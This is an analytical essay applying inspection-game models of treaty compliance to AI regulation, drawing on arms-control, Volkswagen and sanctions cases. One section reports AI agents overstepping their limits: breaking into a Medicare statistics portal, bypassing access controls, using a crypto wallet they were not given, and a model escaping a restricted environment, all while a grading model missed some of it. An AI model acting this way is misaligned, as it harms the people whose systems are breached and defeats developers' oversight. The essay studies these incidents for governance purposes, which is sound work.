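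The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts denied it. President Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992.

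This case strongly favours the modellers. The leadership deliberately violated a clear prohibition and kept doing so under four general secretaries. The case also reverses the argument about routine, because once the leadership had approved the programme, the bureaucracy carried it out as dutifully as it would have carried out the treaty. Chayes and Chayes leave this case out. They write that every Soviet violation the United States alleged, apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar, was open to dispute, and that the long list of allegations did not threaten the security interests the treaties protected. But American reports had since 1984 accused the Soviet Union of violating the biological convention, and Yeltsin's admission came a year before their article. Their discussion is mostly about missile defence, but they should have made this exception to their general claim.

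Iraq gives some support to each side. Before the Gulf War of 1991, its leaders chose to deceive inspectors by running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Part of it was at the Tuwaitha research centre, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq had declared but saw nothing else. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of its undeclared stock and kept few usable records. It also hid its past biological weapons programme until 1995.

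These choices made later compliance very hard to prove. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the American-led invasion in March 2003. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the stockpiles no longer existed and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. According to its report, Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq had such weapons. Some of his senior officers believed it still did until he told them otherwise shortly before the war.

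In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer put more weight on the leadership's trouble controlling its subordinates, some of whom remained evasive even when ordered to cooperate. If that is right, foreign governments made the mistake the objection describes when they saw evasive officials and missing papers and inferred that a single leader had something to hide. In the model's terms, Iraq suffered the penalty for a false alarm. But Saddam Hussein's earlier concealment had made the inference reasonable, and his wish to keep Iran guessing was itself a calculation. The case counts against confident guesses about a state's payoffs at least as much as against treating the state as one actor.

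Volkswagen's emissions violation began among its engineers. According to the statement of facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, supervisors in engine development realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that would meet the American limits on nitrogen oxides and still sell. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. Some employees objected, and a supervisor told the group to continue and not to get caught. Engineers and managers have since received prison sentences. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, has denied wrongdoing.

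The cars passed because regulators tested them in laboratories, under conditions that the software recognised. More tests of the same kind would have found nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on the road with measuring equipment on board. Regulators then questioned the company for more than a year before it admitted the truth.

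The Volkswagen case shows the insider's threshold in practice. The American settlement of 2017 cost the company $4.3 billion. The engineer James Liang was fined $200,000, about 1/20,000 of that sum. He was also sentenced to 40 months in prison, which a company cannot serve for its employees. In 2006 an engineer who expected only to share in a corporate fine would have had very little reason to stop, however large the fine.

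### Violations by AI agents

Somebody at Volkswagen decided to cheat, but OpenAI, a leading AI developer, has published a series of cases in which no human made such a decision. In these cases, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things that nobody at the company had authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by mid-October 2026. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

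The best-documented case is a breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

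OpenAI and the Australian government were then slow to pass on the news. OpenAI waited until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that when the prime minister announced the breach, he said nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

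Nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks. An inspector who had interviewed the staff in July would have received honest but false answers. The inspector could have discovered the breach only from the logs of the agent's actions.

Other incidents raise the same difficulty. In one that Forlini describes, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. A second AI model, which OpenAI used to grade the work, marked some of the agent's responses as correct and others as incorrect but did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another case, an agent found details of a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from the wallet to complete a task.

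The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assessed AI use inside frontier companies in May 2026 and catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. In one, an Anthropic model escaped from a restricted environment onto the open internet. How governments draft a rule on AI development would determine whether such acts violate it, but an agent with access to a company's computers could plausibly break a limit that every human there meant to keep.

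People still made choices that led to these incidents. OpenAI let models use the live internet during training and evaluation, which it has since blocked. The company said it had treated such misbehaviour "largely as a research question", to be reported in research publications, according to SiliconANGLE. In July, OpenAI agents also breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's own technical report showed that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This resembles Scholz's picture of managers who overlook a growing risk because they are busy elsewhere.

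Penalties can still influence such a company, but they do so by affecting which precautions it takes. Suppose that a precaution costs the developer 1 per year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, and that the penalty for a detected incident is 100. If *P* is the detection probability, the precaution saves the developer 0.05 × 100 × *P* = 5*P* in expected penalties each year, so it pays for itself only if *P* is at least 20%. For a deliberate violation with a prize of 1 and the same penalty, the threshold for deterrence is 1%. The threshold for the precaution is higher because the developer pays for it every year, although most years would have passed without an incident anyway. A developer that also fears the harm from the incident itself would take the precaution at a lower detection probability.

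Large penalties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Suppose that outsiders would discover an incident 5% of the time. A developer that never searches its logs expects to lose 5, while one that searches, finds the incident and reports it loses the full 100. Unless the penalty for a self-reported incident is below 5, the developer is better off not knowing. OpenAI found the incidents it disclosed by searching, and it has since introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An inspectorate that treated every incident as deliberate cheating would discourage both searching and internal reporting.

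### How far the modellers can reply

Modellers can answer that it is prudent to plan for a single calculating opponent, and for detection they are largely right. If regulators had assumed that a carmaker would recognise their tests, they would have measured emissions on the road, and it would not have mattered whether the chief executive or an engineer was cheating. Agents that nobody told to hide anything should also be easier to catch than a careful conspirator, provided inspectors can read the logs.

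A state or company that decides as one is easier to deter than an insider who bears a hundredth of the penalty, because it bears the whole penalty. Modeling it as a single actor therefore doesn't capture the worst case for deterrence. A cautious inspectorate should plan for the person with the least to lose among those who could commit the violation alone. For accidents, it should ask what would make better precautions worthwhile.

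For large AI projects, modellers can reply that few people could act alone. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and someone senior has to allocate the chips and the money. If a modest probability of detection deters that person, it is enough to deter the project, even if the engineers would be willing to go ahead. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this reply, since nobody could have built laboratories and factories on that scale without approval from the top.

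The Volkswagen case shows how the reply can fail. Senior managers had to approve the engine, but the software that made it illegal was a detail engineers could add. Similarly, an executive might approve a training run within the agreed limit while a team lets it continue past the limit or misreports the computing power it used. The person at the top also may not bear the whole penalty. The sanctions on Iraq after 1990 fell mainly on ordinary Iraqis, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power through more than twelve years of them. Requiring a named executive to answer personally for the accuracy of each declared run would partly solve both problems, because the executive would have a reason to check the team's work.

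The modellers' remaining argument is that a large organisation has many possible informants. If each person who knows of a violation has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret shared by 50 people has a 5% chance of coming out that year, and one shared by 1,000 people has a 63% chance. Insiders exposed the Soviet programme and eventually Volkswagen's, when an employee disobeyed his superiors in August 2015 and told Californian regulators about the software.

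But both informants came late. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put its staff at more than 30,000. Pasechnik defected about 15 years after Biopreparat was created, so it produced one senior informant in some 450,000 person-years of work. Most of the staff, though, knew only their own part, and the KGB watched them closely. For Volkswagen, a very rough figure is one informant in 360 person-years, if about 40 people knew for nine years. Prosecutors said that about 40 employees deleted documents when the scandal broke. At Volkswagen's rate, a hidden training run that 100 people knew about for six months would come to light about 13% of the time. That is well above the 1% needed to deter a company that loses a hundred times what it stands to gain, but far below the 50% needed to deter an insider who bears a hundredth of the penalty.

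Even 13% may be too high for a company that faces no inspections. The Volkswagen employee spoke only after independent researchers had measured the emissions and regulators were refusing to approve the next year's cars. When an agent breaks a rule without anyone noticing, as in the Medicare breach, nobody can report it until somebody reads the logs.

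## The objection that detection is seldom followed by a penalty

In the inspection game, a penalty automatically follows when an inspector or an informant uncovers a violation. In practice, someone has to impose that penalty, and inspectorates rarely can. The IAEA's staff can report a suspected breach to the agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The board can refer it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. According to Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, the American official Charles Floweree compared compliance to the badly written third act of a play, performed when the audience is already half asleep.

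### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection, What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé warned that a government planning a violation will plan to avoid the penalty as well as detection. It might frighten the injured country out of responding, find a way around the response, or accept it.

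Iklé considered the possible responses to a violation and judged most of them weak. People around the world soon forget a violation. Economic and political sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might decide that its other business with the violator was more important. It could also take what he called restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. If one side tests in secret, for example, the other resumes its own tests. But a violator that expects only this response can gain from cheating without risking a loss. Its penalty *b* is 0, so the deterrence threshold is 100%.

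Only punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than before, could lower the threshold. Iklé thought the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race to impose them.

This sacrifice is a problem for the basic game, which treats the penalty as a fixed number when it is really somebody's decision. Suppose that punishing a violation would cost the injured country 3 and bring it 2 in better behaviour later. It will not punish, and a violator who can work this out will ignore an announced penalty of 4. If the violator is unsure, what matters is the chance *h* that a penalty follows detection. When a caught violator who escapes punishment keeps the prize, the inspector needs

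*P* ≥ 1/(*h*(1 + *r*)).

With a penalty ratio of 4 and a penalty that follows one detection in four, the required detection probability is 80% instead of 20%.

Roberts found that by 2001 governments had far more tools for dealing with violations than Iklé had foreseen, including standing commissions to discuss disputes and a Security Council that sometimes acted. But treaties with many members had made it harder to find anyone willing to use these tools. East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's. Many of America's allies had also stopped trusting American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that some allies must have found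 it more convenient to question the evidence than to act on it.

### Shallow treaties and deep ones

States keep most of their treaties, which may seem odd if penalties are so unreliable. Chayes and Chayes took this as a sign that penalties matter little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states mostly choose to sign treaties that require little change. They compare this to a school orchestra whose rehearsal time has been cut. It may make as few mistakes as before, but only because it now plays easier music.

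"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" measures the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In its numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complies. As a penalty for cheating, the injured country abandons the agreement for a time. A threat to do so for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. As cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation, and even a threat never to cooperate again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

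In the inspection game, a deeper treaty means a larger prize for cheating. If the penalty is 4, deterring cheating takes a detection probability of about 5% under a shallow treaty with a prize of 0.2, and 50% under a deep one with a prize of 4.

Several treaties with good compliance records were shallow. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) let each superpower increase its missiles with multiple warheads by 40%, which was close to what both already planned. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. They cite two economists who concluded that the protocol codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, members of the new World Trade Organization made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected.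 Under the previous system, countries had used sanctions only once.

Downs and colleagues take an example of deliberate cheating from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Japan broke the treaty systematically and often secretly, and one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. American officials knew about or suspected some of Japan's violations, but domestic politics prevented an effective response.

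Two of their other examples are weaker. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. However, the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, so this looks more like the disputes over wording that Chayes and Chayes describe. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was almost twice as heavy as announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after its withdrawal from the treaty took effect.

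Downs and colleagues concede that there are also deep treaties without strong penalties. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles, and they did so. Downs and colleagues suspect that this treaty and others of the period were less deep than they look, because the Soviet government that would have built the missiles was disappearing. That may be right, but it is hard to test. Their argument undermines the inference that penalties are unnecessary because compliance is good. It is much weaker evidence that penalties would make a deep treaty work, because so few deep treaties have been strongly enforced. A binding cap on frontier training runs would be deep, since developers would otherwise exceed it.

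Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, found that the European Union gets better results by combining assistance and enforcement than either side of this debate would expect. Member states break rules both because they benefit and because their administrations lack the capacity to comply. The European Commission first offers money and advice and clarifies ambiguous laws. If a violation persists, the Commission bargains with the government and then takes it to the European Court of Justice, which can impose a fine as a last resort. Tallberg calls this sequence a ladder and concludes that it makes most violations temporary. The court imposed its first such fine in July 2000, when it ordered Greece to pay €20,000 a day until it dealt with an illegal waste tip in Crete. Greece closed the tip in 2001.

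Tallberg also found that assistance and advice from international bodies for trade, the environment and human rights worked better once those bodies added enforcement. But the European system depends on an independent prosecutor and court, and on members that want to remain in the union. A government regulating AI companies on its own territory has something similar, while an international AI inspectorate probably would not.

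### What followed the findings against North Korea and Iran

In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that their samples did not match North Korea's plutonium declaration. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA's board found it in breach, and the Security Council asked it to reconsider leaving. The United States then negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994, in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Roberts notes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, believed the threat of sanctions had helped bring North Korea to this agreement. But the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Security Council adopted its first broad sanctions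 in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the board's finding.

By the inspection game's definition, this violation counts as uncaught because the penalty came after the prize. The sanctions also did not end the programme. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) lists North Korean violations of the NPT, its safeguards agreement and three other agreements between 1992 and 2009, as well as of Security Council resolutions. Inspectors returned for a time after 2007, but have had no access since North Korea expelled them again in 2009. According to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), the IAEA now relies on satellite images and public sources, which showed that the exterior of a further extension to the uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon was complete by late October 2026.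 AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) describes the extension as part of a continuing expansion in the production of weapons-grade material.

Iran, by contrast, faced severe penalties. The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement through years of concealment, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. Those sanctions, and harsher American and European ones, helped produce the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment and expanded inspections. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019. Like a false alarm, a penalty on a complying party makes violation relatively more attractive.

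On 12 June 2025, the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. That amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not been able to for 17 months. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on the day the bombing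 started, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

More strikes followed in February 2026. In June, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, but Iran said the visits would happen only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November, Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed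 cause and effect (PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling.

Iran has something to gain from hiding its uranium, but its argument has some basis. A state that expects an attack has reason to hide its facilities whether or not it wants a bomb, because whatever inspectors learn could help an attacker choose targets. Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to protect its confidential data. In the basic formula, a harsher penalty only strengthens deterrence, but in Iran the harshest penalty available caused inspectors to lose most of what they knew.

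These two cases make the record look worse than it is, because there is no violation to find when a state complies for fear of a penalty. Some successful responses were also made quietly. In January 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected to the United States. Washington pressed Taiwan to shut down the research reactor at the centre of its suspected weapons programme, and Taiwan did so within months. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence, and Washington could withdraw that support without Security Council approval.

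### Inspections that nobody requests and treaties that states leave

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop it. No member has requested one since the convention came into force in 1997. Western governments accused Syria of using chlorine and sarin after it joined in 2013, but they relied on other investigations. Syria's main penalty under the convention was the loss of its voting rights in 2021, and Russia shielded it in the Security Council.

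*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) concludes from the history of arms control that governments don't request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. It proposes that under an AI treaty, unusual patterns in the use of computing power should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would probably get inspectors to more sites. However, a patron powerful enough to discourage an accusation may also be able to block the penalty if an inspection finds a violation.

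Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 shows how easily a powerful state can stop inspections. The treaty limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries had paused inspections during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. After Russia suspended its participation, the United States stopped sharing its data and notifications. This was a restorative response in Iklé's sense, and it left Russia no worse off than the United States. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other on the ground, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

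The basic game does not let the inspected party refuse inspectors or leave the treaty. The party can only comply or violate in secret, and inspectors can visit in either case. Suppose it can also shut them out, take the prize openly and suffer a loss *x* from other states' response. Refusal then yields *d* − *x*, so compliance requires *x* to be at least as large as *d*, in addition to the usual condition on the detection probability.

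With a prize of 1, a penalty of 4 and a detection probability of 30%, a secret violation has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the party complies in the basic game. If it loses only 0.5 by shutting out the inspectors, refusal has a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so it refuses. More visits or better instruments don't change the payoff from refusal.

A low penalty for leaving a treaty also limits the penalty for a secret violation, because a party that is caught can leave instead of accepting its punishment. If it loses the prize and the penalty for leaving is 0.5, then *b* is in effect 0.5 whatever punishment the treaty sets, and the deterrence threshold rises from 20% to 67%.

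The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's leadership in September 2026, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that they were still debating the matter in November. A treaty could discourage withdrawal, for example by obliging a departing member to return equipment received under the agreement. But an automatic penalty for refusing inspectors will sometimes punish a party that has otherwise kept the rules, because a state may refuse for fear of an attack and a company may refuse to protect its trade secrets.

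### Fines for AI developers

Governments have much more power over AI companies than the IAEA has over states, but the fines they have set so far are small compared with what is at stake for the largest developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027 with maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

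OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate it takes in $1 million in just over ten minutes. The maximum European fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company faces a lower maximum fine than its current size suggests. Three per cent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, but OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $390 million.

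Suppose a violation is worth $1 billion to a developer. Whether these fines can deter the violation depends on whether the developer also loses the $1 billion when caught.

| Maximum fine | Detection needed if the developer loses the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 99.9% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 99.7% | Even certain detection is not enough |
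| $390 million (EU, 3% of $13 billion) | 72% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $1.5 billion (EU, 3% of $50 billion) | 40% | 67% |

The middle column shows the usual threshold, *d*/(*b* + *d*). In the last column, the developer gains $1 billion whether or not it is caught and pays the fine only if caught, so the fine times the detection probability has to reach $1 billion. A fine smaller than the gain therefore can't deter the developer, even if detection is certain. In California, an attorney general who could prove 100 separate violations in one episode might obtain $100 million, but this would lower the threshold in the middle column only to 91%.

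These laws may still work for the duties they impose. Publishing a safety framework costs a large company very little, so it gains little by not publishing one, and a public finding of dishonesty could hurt it more than the fine. But most of the duties are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, so good compliance with them would not be evidence that fines of this size could enforce a cap on training.

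The enforcement record is very short. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied the allegation. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

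The EU AI Act is better designed to deal with refusals to cooperate than most arms control treaties. The Commission can fine a provider up to the same maximum for withholding documents or denying it access to a model for evaluation as for breaking the main rules. A provider therefore can't avoid a large fine by accepting a small one for obstruction. It can still leave the European market or withhold a particular model from it. Meta did the latter in 2024, when regulatory uncertainty led it to hold back a model that could process images.

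### Companies that cannot pay, and penalties other than fines

Raising the maximum fine helps only as long as the company can pay it. As Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone who might cause more harm than they can pay for treats any loss beyond their assets as equal to their assets, and so takes too little care. Suppose an accident would do 100 of harm, and a precaution costing 3 would lower its chance from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents 5 of expected harm. But a company with assets of 20 would save only 5% of 20, or 1, in expected payments, so it will not take the precaution.

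The same limit applies to deliberate violations. If a start-up with assets of $200 million could gain $1 billion from a secret training run, its threshold cannot fall below 83%, even if the fine set by law is $10 billion. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a company already close to failure has even less to lose. A regulator could require developers to carry insurance or deposit money in advance, which would raise what they stand to lose.

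Governments can also withhold things that a company needs. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE agreed to pay $892 million for illegally shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. It then told American officials that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid most of them their full bonuses. In April 2018, the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it. ZTE depended on American chips and announced within a month that it had stopped its main operations. A frontier developer depends at least as heavily on advanced chips, and a regulator could also bar it from a market. The European Commission can already require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

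If losing a market would cost a developer $10 billion, a detection probability of only 9% is enough to deter a violation worth $1 billion. But severe penalties also hurt those who impose them, as Iklé expected. The ban on ZTE hurt its American suppliers and became an issue in trade talks with China, and President Trump had it lifted in July 2018 in exchange for a further $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow and new management. If a government would impose the $10 billion loss in only one case out of five, and the developer otherwise keeps its gain, the required detection probability rises to 45%. If detection always led to a $1.5 billion fine and the loss of the gain, the required probability would be 40%. Governments that rely on a handful of developers for defence work or economic growth may find it particularly hard to shut one of them down.

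### Removing the prize

In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high probability of discovery deters violators by lowering the expected benefit, whether or not sanctions follow. A country that discovers a secret weapon can build a defence against it, and a regulator can take away what a company gained from a violation.

How well this works depends on what the violation cost. Suppose that a violation costs *k* to carry out and would be worth *v* if it succeeded, and that the only response to detection is to remove the gain. The prize *d* is then *v* − *k* and the penalty *b* is the wasted cost *k*, so the deterrence threshold is

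1 − *k*/*v*.

A hidden training run that costs $0.5 billion and would be worth $1.5 billion has a detection threshold of 67%. A $1.5 billion fine lowers it to 33%. If the run would be worth $50 billion, the threshold without a fine is 99%. Chayes and Chayes are therefore right about violations that cost nearly as much as they bring in, but Iklé's objection to restorative measures applies to their reply when violations are cheap and valuable.

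Some violators have had to give up what their violation produced. The United States made clear that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was standing, and in 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The Soviet Union had spent years building the radar and gained nothing from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo storage company Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. The commission did not impose a fine.

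A regulator can remove only what it can find. The strikes on Iran wrecked its enrichment plants but left its enriched uranium unaccounted for. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few storage drives, so an order to delete them is hard to verify. Rivals can erase a developer's lead without finding the weights if they restart their own development in time. But nobody can confiscate what the engineers learned from the training run, and a developer that has already used the model to build its next one keeps part of the gain.

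## The objection that the prize from covert frontier AI has no known limit

A secret AI project might make a violator so strong that others could no longer take away what it had gained. Suppose a government or developer built superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task) before anyone noticed. The builder might then be able to disable its rivals' weapons and computer networks, and nobody could fine it, impose sanctions or make it delete the system. Writers on AI strategy call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

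### A violation that puts the violator out of reach

The inspection game represents an advantage of this kind as a very large prize. With a penalty of 4, the deterrence threshold is 99.6% for a prize of 1,000 and 99.9996% for a prize of a million.

Several plans for controlling AI assume such a prize. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. In a 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett judge that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a different agreement between the same two countries that would delay superintelligence from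 2030 to 2040. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which each power deters the other from seeking a decisive advantage by threatening to sabotage its projects.

None of these authors objects to inspections, and all of their plans need some way to monitor the other side. But if the prize from covert frontier AI has no known limit, as they assume, it is hard to rely on occasional inspections to deter violations. Complying also becomes frightening, because a rival might be pursuing that prize in secret. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that a country that fears a rival's secret project will be tempted to start its own first. The basic inspection game leaves out this fear, because a party that complies receives 0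 whatever anyone else does.

People who say that the prize has no limit may mean one of three things, each with quite different consequences for the model. They may mean only that it is very large. They may mean that it is literally unbounded, in which case expected values stop giving usable answers. Or they may mean that nobody can estimate it, or even tell whether it is positive, because a superintelligence that escaped its builder's control could destroy the builder too.

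### Gan's model of a secret breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause frontier AI development while they continue safety research. Either country can attempt a breakout, which is a secret advance beyond the agreed limits. A breakout succeeds if the other country does not respond in time.

Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at a further 4, which Gan calls *Z*. If both pause or both develop the technology, each expects half of the control. A catastrophe would destroy everything either country values. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops the technology and 40% if both do. Developing it lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

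| What happens | Calculation | Country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country breaks out and nobody answers | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

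Monitoring changes this by giving the other country a chance to respond. Findings arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per month, and they are always true. The response window, *w*, is the time from the start of a violation until a response would be too late. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If one arrives, the other country restarts its own programme and the payoffs become those of the race.

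In the inspection game's terms, the prize is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. The penalty is the collapse of the agreement into a race, which costs the violator 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The deterrence threshold is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. With a window of 12 months, the countries need about 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, a continuing violation would go undetected for 31 months on average.

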